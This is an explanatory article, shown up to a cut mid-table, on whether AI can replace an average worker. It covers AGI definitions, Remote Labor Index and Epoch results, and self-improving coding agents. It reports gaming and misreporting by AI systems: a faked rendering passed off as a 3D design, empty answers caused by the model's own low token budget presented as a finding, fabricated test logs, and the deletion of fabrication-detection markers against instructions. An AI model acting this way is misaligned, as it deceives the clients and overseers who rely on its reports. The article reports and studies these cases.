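# What AI would need before it could replace an average worker: self-programming, learning new rules and genuine creativity

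## What would it mean for AI to replace an average worker?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text, program computers and operate office software, but people disagree about how much paid work these systems can take over. Many people think AI cannot replace an average worker until it can reprogram itself, learn new logic instead of taking in more data, and create something more than an approximation of what people have already made. Almost every term in these requirements has more than one meaning, so a system may meet a requirement in one sense but not in another.

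Much of the public argument uses a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with the breadth of human mental ability. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Their answer depends on which definition of AGI they use, and some of the oldest definitions are about jobs.

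### What "replace" can mean

In the narrowest sense, AI replaces a worker at a single task, such as drafting a letter or reading a scan, and a person checks the result and decides what to do with it. Doing a whole job unsupervised requires much more, because a worker also has to notice which tasks need doing, put them in order, handle cases that fit no procedure, and answer for the outcome. In a purely economic sense, AI replaces workers when an employer needs fewer people for the same output, however the work is divided between staff and software.

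Radiology shows that AI can outperform people at a task without replacing them in the job. About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet noticed. Chace (2025), in *The Road to Superintelligence*, observed that machines had since become better than people at reading scans, but radiologists still had their jobs. They also discuss scans with colleagues, compare notes about patients, make decisions and refer their findings onward, all in a hospital, which is much messier than a laboratory. Chace conceded that it is surprisingly hard to specify everything radiologists do that a machine cannot, which makes it difficult to name the missing capability in advance.

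An employer can need fewer workers even if AI takes over no one's whole job. Suppose ten clerks each spend two days of a five-day week copying figures from one system to another. Software that does the copying frees twenty of their fifty working days, and six clerks could cover the remaining thirty. The employer might instead keep all ten and take on more customers. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development compares AI's abilities with the demands of occupations, also cautions that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

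The view that AI needs the three capabilities to replace a worker is most meaningful when applied to whole jobs. Hardly anyone would defend it for single tasks, because spreadsheets took over sums from bookkeepers without being able to reprogram themselves.

### Which worker is average

"Average worker" may mean the median person in a given occupation, such as accountancy or plumbing. That person is trained, so the standard is high, and an AI that matched the median accountant would not thereby have shown that it could match the median plumber. The phrase may instead mean someone with a typical job in the economy. Many jobs consist of cooking, lifting, driving, cleaning or caring for people, and an AI without a capable body can't do them, however well it reasons. Often people mean, without saying so, someone who does remote office work through a screen, which is the kind of worker a language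 model has the best chance of replacing.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, propose a different average in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would give the same tests to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Each system would then be placed in the human distribution, where a system at the median does at least as well as half the sample and one at the 99th percentile does at least as well as almost everyone. This compares AI with an average person rather than an average worker, and the median adult could not work as a radiologist or a welder without long training. Burnell and colleagues also write that research has not yet shown how each mental faculty relates to practical work.

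Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who co-wrote that framework, distinguishes AI that matches typical people from AI that matches exceptional ones. "Minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Requiring an AI to compose a symphony before it can replace a payroll clerk applies the standard for full AGI to a job that calls for minimal AGI.

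The answer depends on the worker. *The OECD AI exposure measure* places current AI closest to occupations built on routine information processing, administration and codifiable tasks, and furthest from those that call for contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that, across roughly 900 occupations, the gap between AI's rated abilities and those required on paper had effectively closed for office and administrative support. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison does not require testing AI in the job.

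### How developers build a model and put it to use

A current AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned, and no programmer writes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides the making of a system into stages.

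In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous collection of text, images and other material from across the internet. For text, the network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with what the human author actually wrote, then slightly adjusts the weights so that the true continuation would have received a higher probability. After billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, the developers have a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular use. The suspicion that AI can only approximate human work comes from this stage, in which the network is trained to approximate human text.

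Post-training changes the model's training target. Developers may first train the model further on chosen examples from a field. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can be based on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a verifier, which is any procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a test suite. A verifier doesn't have to compare an answer with anything a person wrote, so a solution without human precedent can earn full reward.

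After that the weights normally stop changing, so customers use the same model in every conversation until the developer trains another version. During use, the model can still pick up a task from its context, the text in front of it, which may hold instructions, worked examples or an entire manual. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so what the model picked up is lost when the text is gone. Continual learning would mean gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience during use, without losing what the system knew before. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or in context.

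An employer would use a model together with its harness, which Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* defines as all the code, configuration and execution logic around the model. In a repeating loop, the harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, the model returns text that requests an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next round. A model that works towards a goal over many steps in this way is called an agent. Long jobs produce more text than the context can hold. On its engineering blog, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two ways to handle this without changing the model's weights. The model can save a summary of its context, or it can write notes to files that later sessions can read.

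How capable an AI looks therefore depends partly on its harness. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. This is a problem for a test of intelligence, but it should matter less to an employer, whose human staff also use tools.

### What each of the three conditions could mean

Self-programming could mean editing the harness, the software that runs an AI agent. A harness consists of ordinary code and text instructions, so an agent with a code editor and the right permissions can in principle rewrite parts of it. Self-programming could also mean changing the model's weights, which hold its learned abilities. Weights are too numerous and obscure to edit like a program, so in practice the system would have to choose training data or set up a training run for itself. Some cases are harder to classify. According to Fried,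 OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, so AI helped to set the weights of an AI, though not its own. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, describes a much stronger capability called "Recursive AI", which could conduct all of AI research and development and produce markedly more advanced systems without human input. The paper lists it separately from AGI, as something that might come before or after.

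The demand that AI learn new logic combines two abilities. The first is generalisation, which means grasping a general rule and applying it to cases that were not in the training data. The second is retaining a skill after learning it. Hendrycks and colleagues test for these separately. Their "on-the-spot reasoning" category includes working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on right and wrong answers, while "long-term memory storage" includes formatting a balance sheet to a standard that someone explained earlier in the week. A model whose weights no longer change after training could do well on the sorting task but fail the balance-sheet task.

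The OECD divides abilities in nearly the same way. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) describes AI on five-level scales in nine domains. Vision, handling objects and robotics concern the physical world. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, dealing with other people, critical thinking (which includes monitoring one's own reasoning), and a combined domain of knowledge, learning and memory. On the scale for that combined domain, a level 3 system generalises to novel situations but cannot learn in real time, and a level 4 system learns incrementally through interaction with the world. Perhaps oddly, the examples for level 3 are writing, illustration and programming, whereas level 4 covers household tasks, support for the elderly and work on an open factory floor. By that ordering, continued learning matters more for a home help than for a programmer. The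 OECD based the ordering on an analysis of how systems work, not on trials in those jobs.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished creative ideas that are new to their maker from those that are new to the world, and the OECD's creativity scale builds partly on her work. A shop assistant who works out a better way to arrange a display has been creative in the first sense, even if a thousand others thought of it earlier. That sense is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because it is hard to establish whether an idea was already in its training data.

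"More than approximate what people have made" could refer to very different levels on the OECD's creativity scale. Level 1 is replication, like a cover band's. Level 2 already counts as moving beyond imitation, with outputs that are both valuable and novel, and level 3 adds surprise. Level 4 mirrors the creativity of the general population, for example in a wedding speech that fits the couple. Only at level 5 does a system introduce new aesthetics or paradigms on a par with those of world-class creators. The OECD thought language models could not transform human thought because they rely on human text, a doubt similar in spirit to Ada Lovelace's, but its examples of current AI include GPT-4o, which is now old. Burnell and colleagues left creativity out of their ten faculties. They reason that creative work is supposed to be novel and good, but that judgments of how good it is depend heavily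 on the judge and the field, and that both qualities may simply belong to intelligent behaviour in general. They would instead test ingredients of creativity, such as flexible thinking.

### Defining AGI by work or by ability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts a proposal by Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, to replace Alan Turing's conversation test with an "employment test" of whether machines can do the jobs that people hold. OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) also focuses on work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify how the system works inside, so a frozen model with a good harness would qualify if it did the work.

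The wording proved too loose for a contract. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to define that moment. One reported version set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI. New terms in April 2026 made payments independent of technological progress, which Willison took to be the end of the clause. Profit is also a poor proxy for intelligence because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

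Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ability, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of test data, and weighted each at 10 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. On-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 points, while long-term memory storage stayed at 0. These figures date from October 2025 and are included as history, since several models have been released since then. Hendrycks and colleagues also cautioned against relying on the total, because a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia if it scored 0 for memory storage.

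The two ability-based frameworks disagree about what counts as a remedy for missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts and external search as "capability contortions" that hide the problem and will not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by how well it keeps track of information, whatever mechanism it uses. Their approach seems better for judging whether AI could replace a worker, provided that the tests last long enough to expose workarounds that fail only after a few weeks.

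Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as requiring lasting memory. That does not show that a given job requires it, and they state that their AGI score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Self-programming has the least support in these frameworks. It is not a separate item among the OECD's nine domains or on either of the other two lists of ten abilities, although the upper levels of some OECD scales mention self-improvement.

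### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. A radiologist must be able to interpret scans, so that ability is necessary for the job. It is not sufficient, because a radiologist who interpreted every scan perfectly but could not discuss a patient with a surgeon, or decide which case was urgent, would soon lose the job.

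"AI cannot replace a worker until it can do X" is a claim that X is necessary. A single AI that held an average job without X, doing all of the work unsupervised, would refute it. No number of failures by AI systems that lack X can prove it, because those failures may have another cause, such as unreliability. The claim that an AI with all three capabilities could replace a worker is a claim that they are sufficient, which would be refuted by a system that had all three and still could not hold the job.

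People who list what machines lack tend to confuse what would be sufficient with what is necessary. Chace lists 21 features that humans have and machines do not, beginning with conscious experience, and expects that acquiring them all would be enough, or very nearly enough, for AI to perform any cognitive task an adult can. But Chace acknowledges that philosophers and scientists disagree vigorously about whether consciousness is necessary, and the same question applies to the other 20 features. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. A payroll clerk needs sleep to do the job well, for example, but that doesn't mean payroll software does.

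## How much of a worker's job can AI do now?

Most AI benchmarks are a poor measure of how much of a worker's job AI can do, because they consist of short problems with answers that are easy to grade. Since late 2025, researchers have also given AI agents whole projects that clients had once paid people to do, and compared the results with the people's work. The best agent available matched the professional on one project in forty in October 2025, and on about two in five by November 2026.

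### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test behind those figures in *Remote Labor Index*. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, or Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects. After filtering these and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, data analysis and game development. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the deliverable a professional produced.

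The professionals valued the projects at $143,991 in total, or $600 each on average. (Mazeika and colleagues report a mean of $632.60, which does not match their total.) A few expensive projects raise the average, and the median price was only $200. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, so a typical one is a day or two of work with a clear end, much more than a benchmark question but much less than a job.

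An AI agent receives the brief and the input files and has to produce the deliverable without help. Three human evaluators then independently compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They give a 1 if it falls short, a 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a 3 if it is better overall. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

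Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but dropped them because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence that their judgements were reliable than it seems, because almost every deliverable failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Agreement matters more now that agents pass many projects, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

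The index leaves out much of what makes up a job, including physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and teamwork. The brief and files contain everything the agent needs, so the index doesn't test whether the agent would have noticed that the work needed doing. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded.

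The index is harder than most jobs in another respect, because it compares AI with a specialist on each project. Hardly any freelancer could design a ring, animate an advertisement, draw a floor plan and mix a soundtrack to a professional standard. An AI could fail most of these and still be good at ordinary office tasks. Mazeika and colleagues themselves cite GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks common to many professions, as evidence that models were already close to human level in 2025 at some writing, web search and administrative work. A payroll clerk's work is more like the tasks in GDPval than like 3D modelling, although a clerk also has to connect the tasks.

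### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

The best-performing agent in October 2025, Manus, passed six projects, which together were worth $1,720, or 1.2 per cent of the value of the whole set. The July 2026 results in the table below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November results, which Anthropic published when it released Claude Fable 5.2, are from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The project counts are calculated from the rates.

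| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

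The figure to use for Fable 5 is 15.8 per cent, which appears in the current version of the Center for AI Safety's post and on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Many reports give 16.1 per cent instead, including Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and Human Progress, which quotes an earlier version of the post. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five passes out of 218 make 16.1 per cent. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. The current figure fits 38 passes out of 240, so evaluators presumably judged the remaining projects later and accepted three of them.

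Some of the rise probably comes from the harness rather than the models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding agent, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files and checked them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety introduced this loop because agents tend to overrate their own work, and found that it improved results.

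The testers also raised the spending cap. Scale Labs describes an original cap of $30 per project. In July it was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charged more per word fragment. If Fable 5 had used the full $150 on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. Actual costs were lower, because the testers chose caps that most projects would not reach. With a success rate of 41.3 per cent, each accepted project would cost at most about $360 under the same cap, and the client would still have to find out which projects had succeeded.

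Progress on the index has been hard to predict, even for the people who run it. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who leads security and policy research at Scale AI and helped to create the index, said in June 2026 that she did not expect agents' abilities to improve quickly, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). The best rate was then 4.2 per cent, and it nearly quadrupled the following month. Hinchcliffe estimates that the rate doubled roughly every three months over the past year, but warns against projecting that trend forward. The warning is sound, if only because doubling a rate of 41.3 per cent twice would take it above 100 per cent.

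The length of a project is also a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. In programming, AI tends to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for this pattern in the index and did not find it. Models finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly. Employers therefore can't assume that AI will take over a job's short tasks before its long ones.

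### Why people still have to judge the work

Paying three people to inspect every deliverable is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge, an agent that opened both versions in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The testers adjusted its strictness until it passed around 3 per cent of older models' projects, about the same share as human evaluators had. When given newer models' work, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.3 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3 per cent. It ranked the models almost correctly, but its pass rates for these two were between two and three times those of the human evaluators.

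One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which an architect would render from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that wasn't in it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry. Operating professional software is among the weakest skills of current agents, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults as an AI worker.

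This matters for replacement because somebody has to decide whether the work is good enough to use. If an agent does a two-day project in an hour but an architect must spend half a day checking it for hidden faults, the employer saves time but still needs the architect.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, starting with that of one researcher, Anson Ho. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho gave agents three tasks that had been done at Epoch, mostly by himself. The agents failed all three, although Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

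Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports. They tested six leading models on tasks from five categories of Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each task had a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65 per cent of the rubric items on average.

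An AI that scores 65 per cent on a task can still leave people with more than 35 per cent of the work. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and the AI meets 13. The manager does not know which seven it missed, so someone has to check all 20 and fix the seven. Those seven may also take most of the effort. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled with the harder work of turning them into experiments that someone could run. The researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

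A single missed item can also ruin the others. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text each model may produce, so low that 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report on that experiment could have clear writing, correct arithmetic and good charts and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

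The design task went wrong more visibly. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and had to produce a graphic, but it put so much information into the chart that the point was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. In general, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to exercise judgement or pick up a pattern from examples.

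In a later round that included newer models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others, and none met the standard for employees. Yet Fable 5.2 had matched or beaten professionals on 41.3 per cent of freelance projects. Both results can be true because the freelance briefs contain all the necessary information, while Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context. A model can also do some tasks well and still average below the standard. It is debatable which test is closer to an ordinary job, but most employees work in organisations with unwritten habits.

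The Automation Reports also understate progress in one way, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. For this task, a gradual improvement in quality led to a sudden change in who does it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts abrupt surges of AI ability in small sets of tasks with a broad and more continuous rise. Even under a continuous rise, a worker might notice nothing for years and then lose several tasks in a few months, as checking the AI's work becomes faster than doing each task by hand.

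### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators recorded in 2025 and found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 per cent, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6 per cent and inconsistencies in 14.8 per cent. One deliverable could have several faults. The Washington Post (2026) examined some of the work and described data graphics that looked adequate at first glance but had overlapping text, countries without data and legends in the wrong colours. Current agents probably deliver fewer corrupt files than those of 2025, but other kinds of fault still appeared in the newer tests. The table groups the recorded failures by the complaint a manager would make.

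| Kind of failure | Recorded examples |
|---|---|
| Incomplete or broken work | Eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes; missing source files; empty or corrupt files |
| Poor judgement | A chart crammed with information; crude prongs on an engagement ring; research ideas without a workable experiment |
| Missed context | Floor plans that do not match the client's sketches; a house that changes its appearance from one view to the next |
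| Weak checking of its own work | Empty answers caused by a low token budget and reported as a finding; overlapping text; wrong legend colours |

These kinds overlap. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart may reflect poor judgement about what a reader can absorb, or a failure to infer Epoch's style from the examples. The fake bathroom picture fits none of the rows well, because GPT-5.5 replaced the requested work with something that only looked like it. An employee who did this would be in more serious trouble than one who carelessly forgot a file.

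Sehwag described the problem as reliability. She said agents can do parts of a project but have trouble understanding the brief, finishing every component and combining them into a coherent whole. Scale AI similarly noticed in the early results that agents did well when creating something new from a simple prompt, but badly when editing existing material or following precise instructions with many steps.

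That pattern fits poorly with the idea that AI is held back by a lack of creativity, at least the kind that clients pay freelancers for. The few successes in 2025 were mostly creative projects, such as logos, advertisements and sound effects for a video game. Many of the failures were mundane, such as a video that lasted only eight seconds. That mistake doesn't show a lack of originality, and a person would have noticed it by playing the video. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when this required looking at or interacting with the result, as in architecture and games.

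A record of what went wrong doesn't by itself identify the missing ability. An agent may miss a client's preference because it cannot learn from examples, because it learned the preference earlier and lost it, or because it never opened the right file. If the second agent in a critic loop can get the first to correct a fault, the model already had enough skill to do the work properly and needed only a better procedure.

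### What employment figures can show

US employment figures gave little sign in late summer 2026 that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (August)* (Berger, 2026) put unemployment at 4.14 per cent in August, up 0.05 percentage points in a month, while employers added 162,000 jobs. By late September, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported mounting evidence that the year's labour market recovery had regained some momentum. Companies also seem to use AI less than the industry claims, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis described in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026).

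Such figures can rule out mass replacement, but a smaller amount would barely change them. If an occupation employed one worker in a hundred and AI eliminated a tenth of its jobs, unemployment would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, even if none of these people found other work. That is twice the change from July to August. Employers can also shrink a department without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, in which case the loss falls on applicants who might have got those jobs.

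Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI depend on how the companies explain the cuts. One chief executive may attribute cuts to AI when they followed weak sales, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Some employers may also dismiss people because they expect AI to do the work, before any system has shown that it can. These counts could therefore be too high or too low, and they would not show whether AI did the work afterwards.

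Other plans involve moving staff instead of dismissing them. In a Salesforce survey of 200 heads of human resources, which 商傳媒 also reports, 89 per cent believed AI agents would help them reassign duties, and they expected to redeploy about 23 per cent of employees. These are managers' expectations, and reassigning an employee may still leave one fewer vacancy elsewhere.

Freelance work should react faster than regular employment, because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. So AI is creating some work on Upwork, which supplied most of the Remote Labor Index. But we can't tell from these larger budgets how many projects clients no longer post because AI now does the work.

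Timing limits all of this evidence. Employers need months to choose a system, connect it to their software and reorganise the work around it, so employment can stay stable for some time after AI can do a task. The August unemployment figure also predates Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced on 9 November at a lower price than its predecessor.

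## Can an AI system rewrite its own program?

AI agents did better at freelance projects after the Center for AI Safety gave them a second agent as a critic. People designed that step, but it was ordinary software, and an agent able to edit its own software might have added it without help. Researchers have since built several systems that improve themselves by editing their own software. The idea is older than language models, and an early rigorous version was much stricter, requiring the machine to prove that a change was worthwhile before making it.

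### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. One part of the program interacts with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal.

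The goal takes the form of a utility function, a number for how well things can be expected to go from now on. In Schmidhuber's main example, this is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with candidate proofs, and the machine adopts a rewrite only after finding a proof that

utility(rewrite now) > utility(keep the present code).

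The proof only has to show which value is larger, not calculate either one. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more than the moment it takes to install the faster version.

If the machine keeps its present code, it continues searching and may find a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring a utility of 10, but another hour of searching would bring 12, even after allowing for the delay. Keeping the code is then worth 12, so the machine rejects the rewrite. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for an alternative. The machine can also replace its proof searcher or its goal, but a new goal has to be better by the standard of the old one.

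To keep this guarantee, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some good rewrites could stay out of reach even with unlimited computing power. In practice, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, whether a new testing tool helps a language model program better depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the tool's effect, but it can be tested by installing the tool and observing the results.

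### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system begins with one simple coding agent, made up of a frozen model (a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. An archive holds this agent and all its working descendants. In the experiment on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in existing software, each round went as follows:

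1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have better odds, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt a further 140.
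5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were ones a human engineer might make. Agents learned to open selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, replace an exact piece of text, and try a task several times before having a model choose the best attempt.

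Two control experiments suggest why the system worked. In one, only the original agent could make changes, and scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so each new agent replaced the one before it. A bad edit then handicapped all later agents, and the system made very little progress. The full system could return to older agents and build on weak ones. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents.

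Some of the apparent gain in such a search is luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used to compare agents, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, a gain of 24 points, compared with 16.5 on the full benchmark. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates how much luck can add. If a system tests its starting agent and 99 altered versions, none of them truly better, the best score will on average exceed the starting score by about 2.5 standard deviations of the random error. For an agent that solves 14 per cent of tasks, the standard deviation on a 50-task test is about 5 percentage points, so a search that achieved nothing could appear to gain 12 points, assuming that the errors are independent. The gain on the full benchmark is better evidence, because most of those tasks played no part in choosing the agent.

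The improved harness also worked with models it had not been developed for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. It had done no better than its predecessor with the original harness, which shows how much ability a poor harness can hide. The gains transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

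One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant fees for using the models. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed systems.

Testing also rewards anything that raises the score. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the project, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of passed software tests without running them. The log became part of its context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested. When the researchers asked the system to reduce such fabrications, some versions deleted the markers that the scoring code used to detect them, despite explicit instructions not to, and one of these versions received a perfect score. Requiring proof would not necessarily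 have prevented this, because a Gödel machine also optimizes whatever measure people have written down, even a bad one.

### Why a good agent can be a poor parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents, which makes sense only if agents that program well tend to produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that this tendency is weak. They compared each agent's rating in completed searches with the best score that any of its descendants reached. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings predicted descendants' success perfectly, and 0 that they were no help. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ratings had a correlation of 0.29 on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. The system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, always lets the best-rated agent make the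 next edit, but its ratings were about as poor at predicting descendants' success, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.27.

Wang and colleagues instead rate an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so they estimate it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

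clade score = tasks passed by the whole clade ÷ tasks attempted by the whole clade.

In the invented tree below, the starting agent has two children, A and B, each with two children of its own. Every agent has attempted ten tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Own passes | Own score | Clade passes | Clade score |
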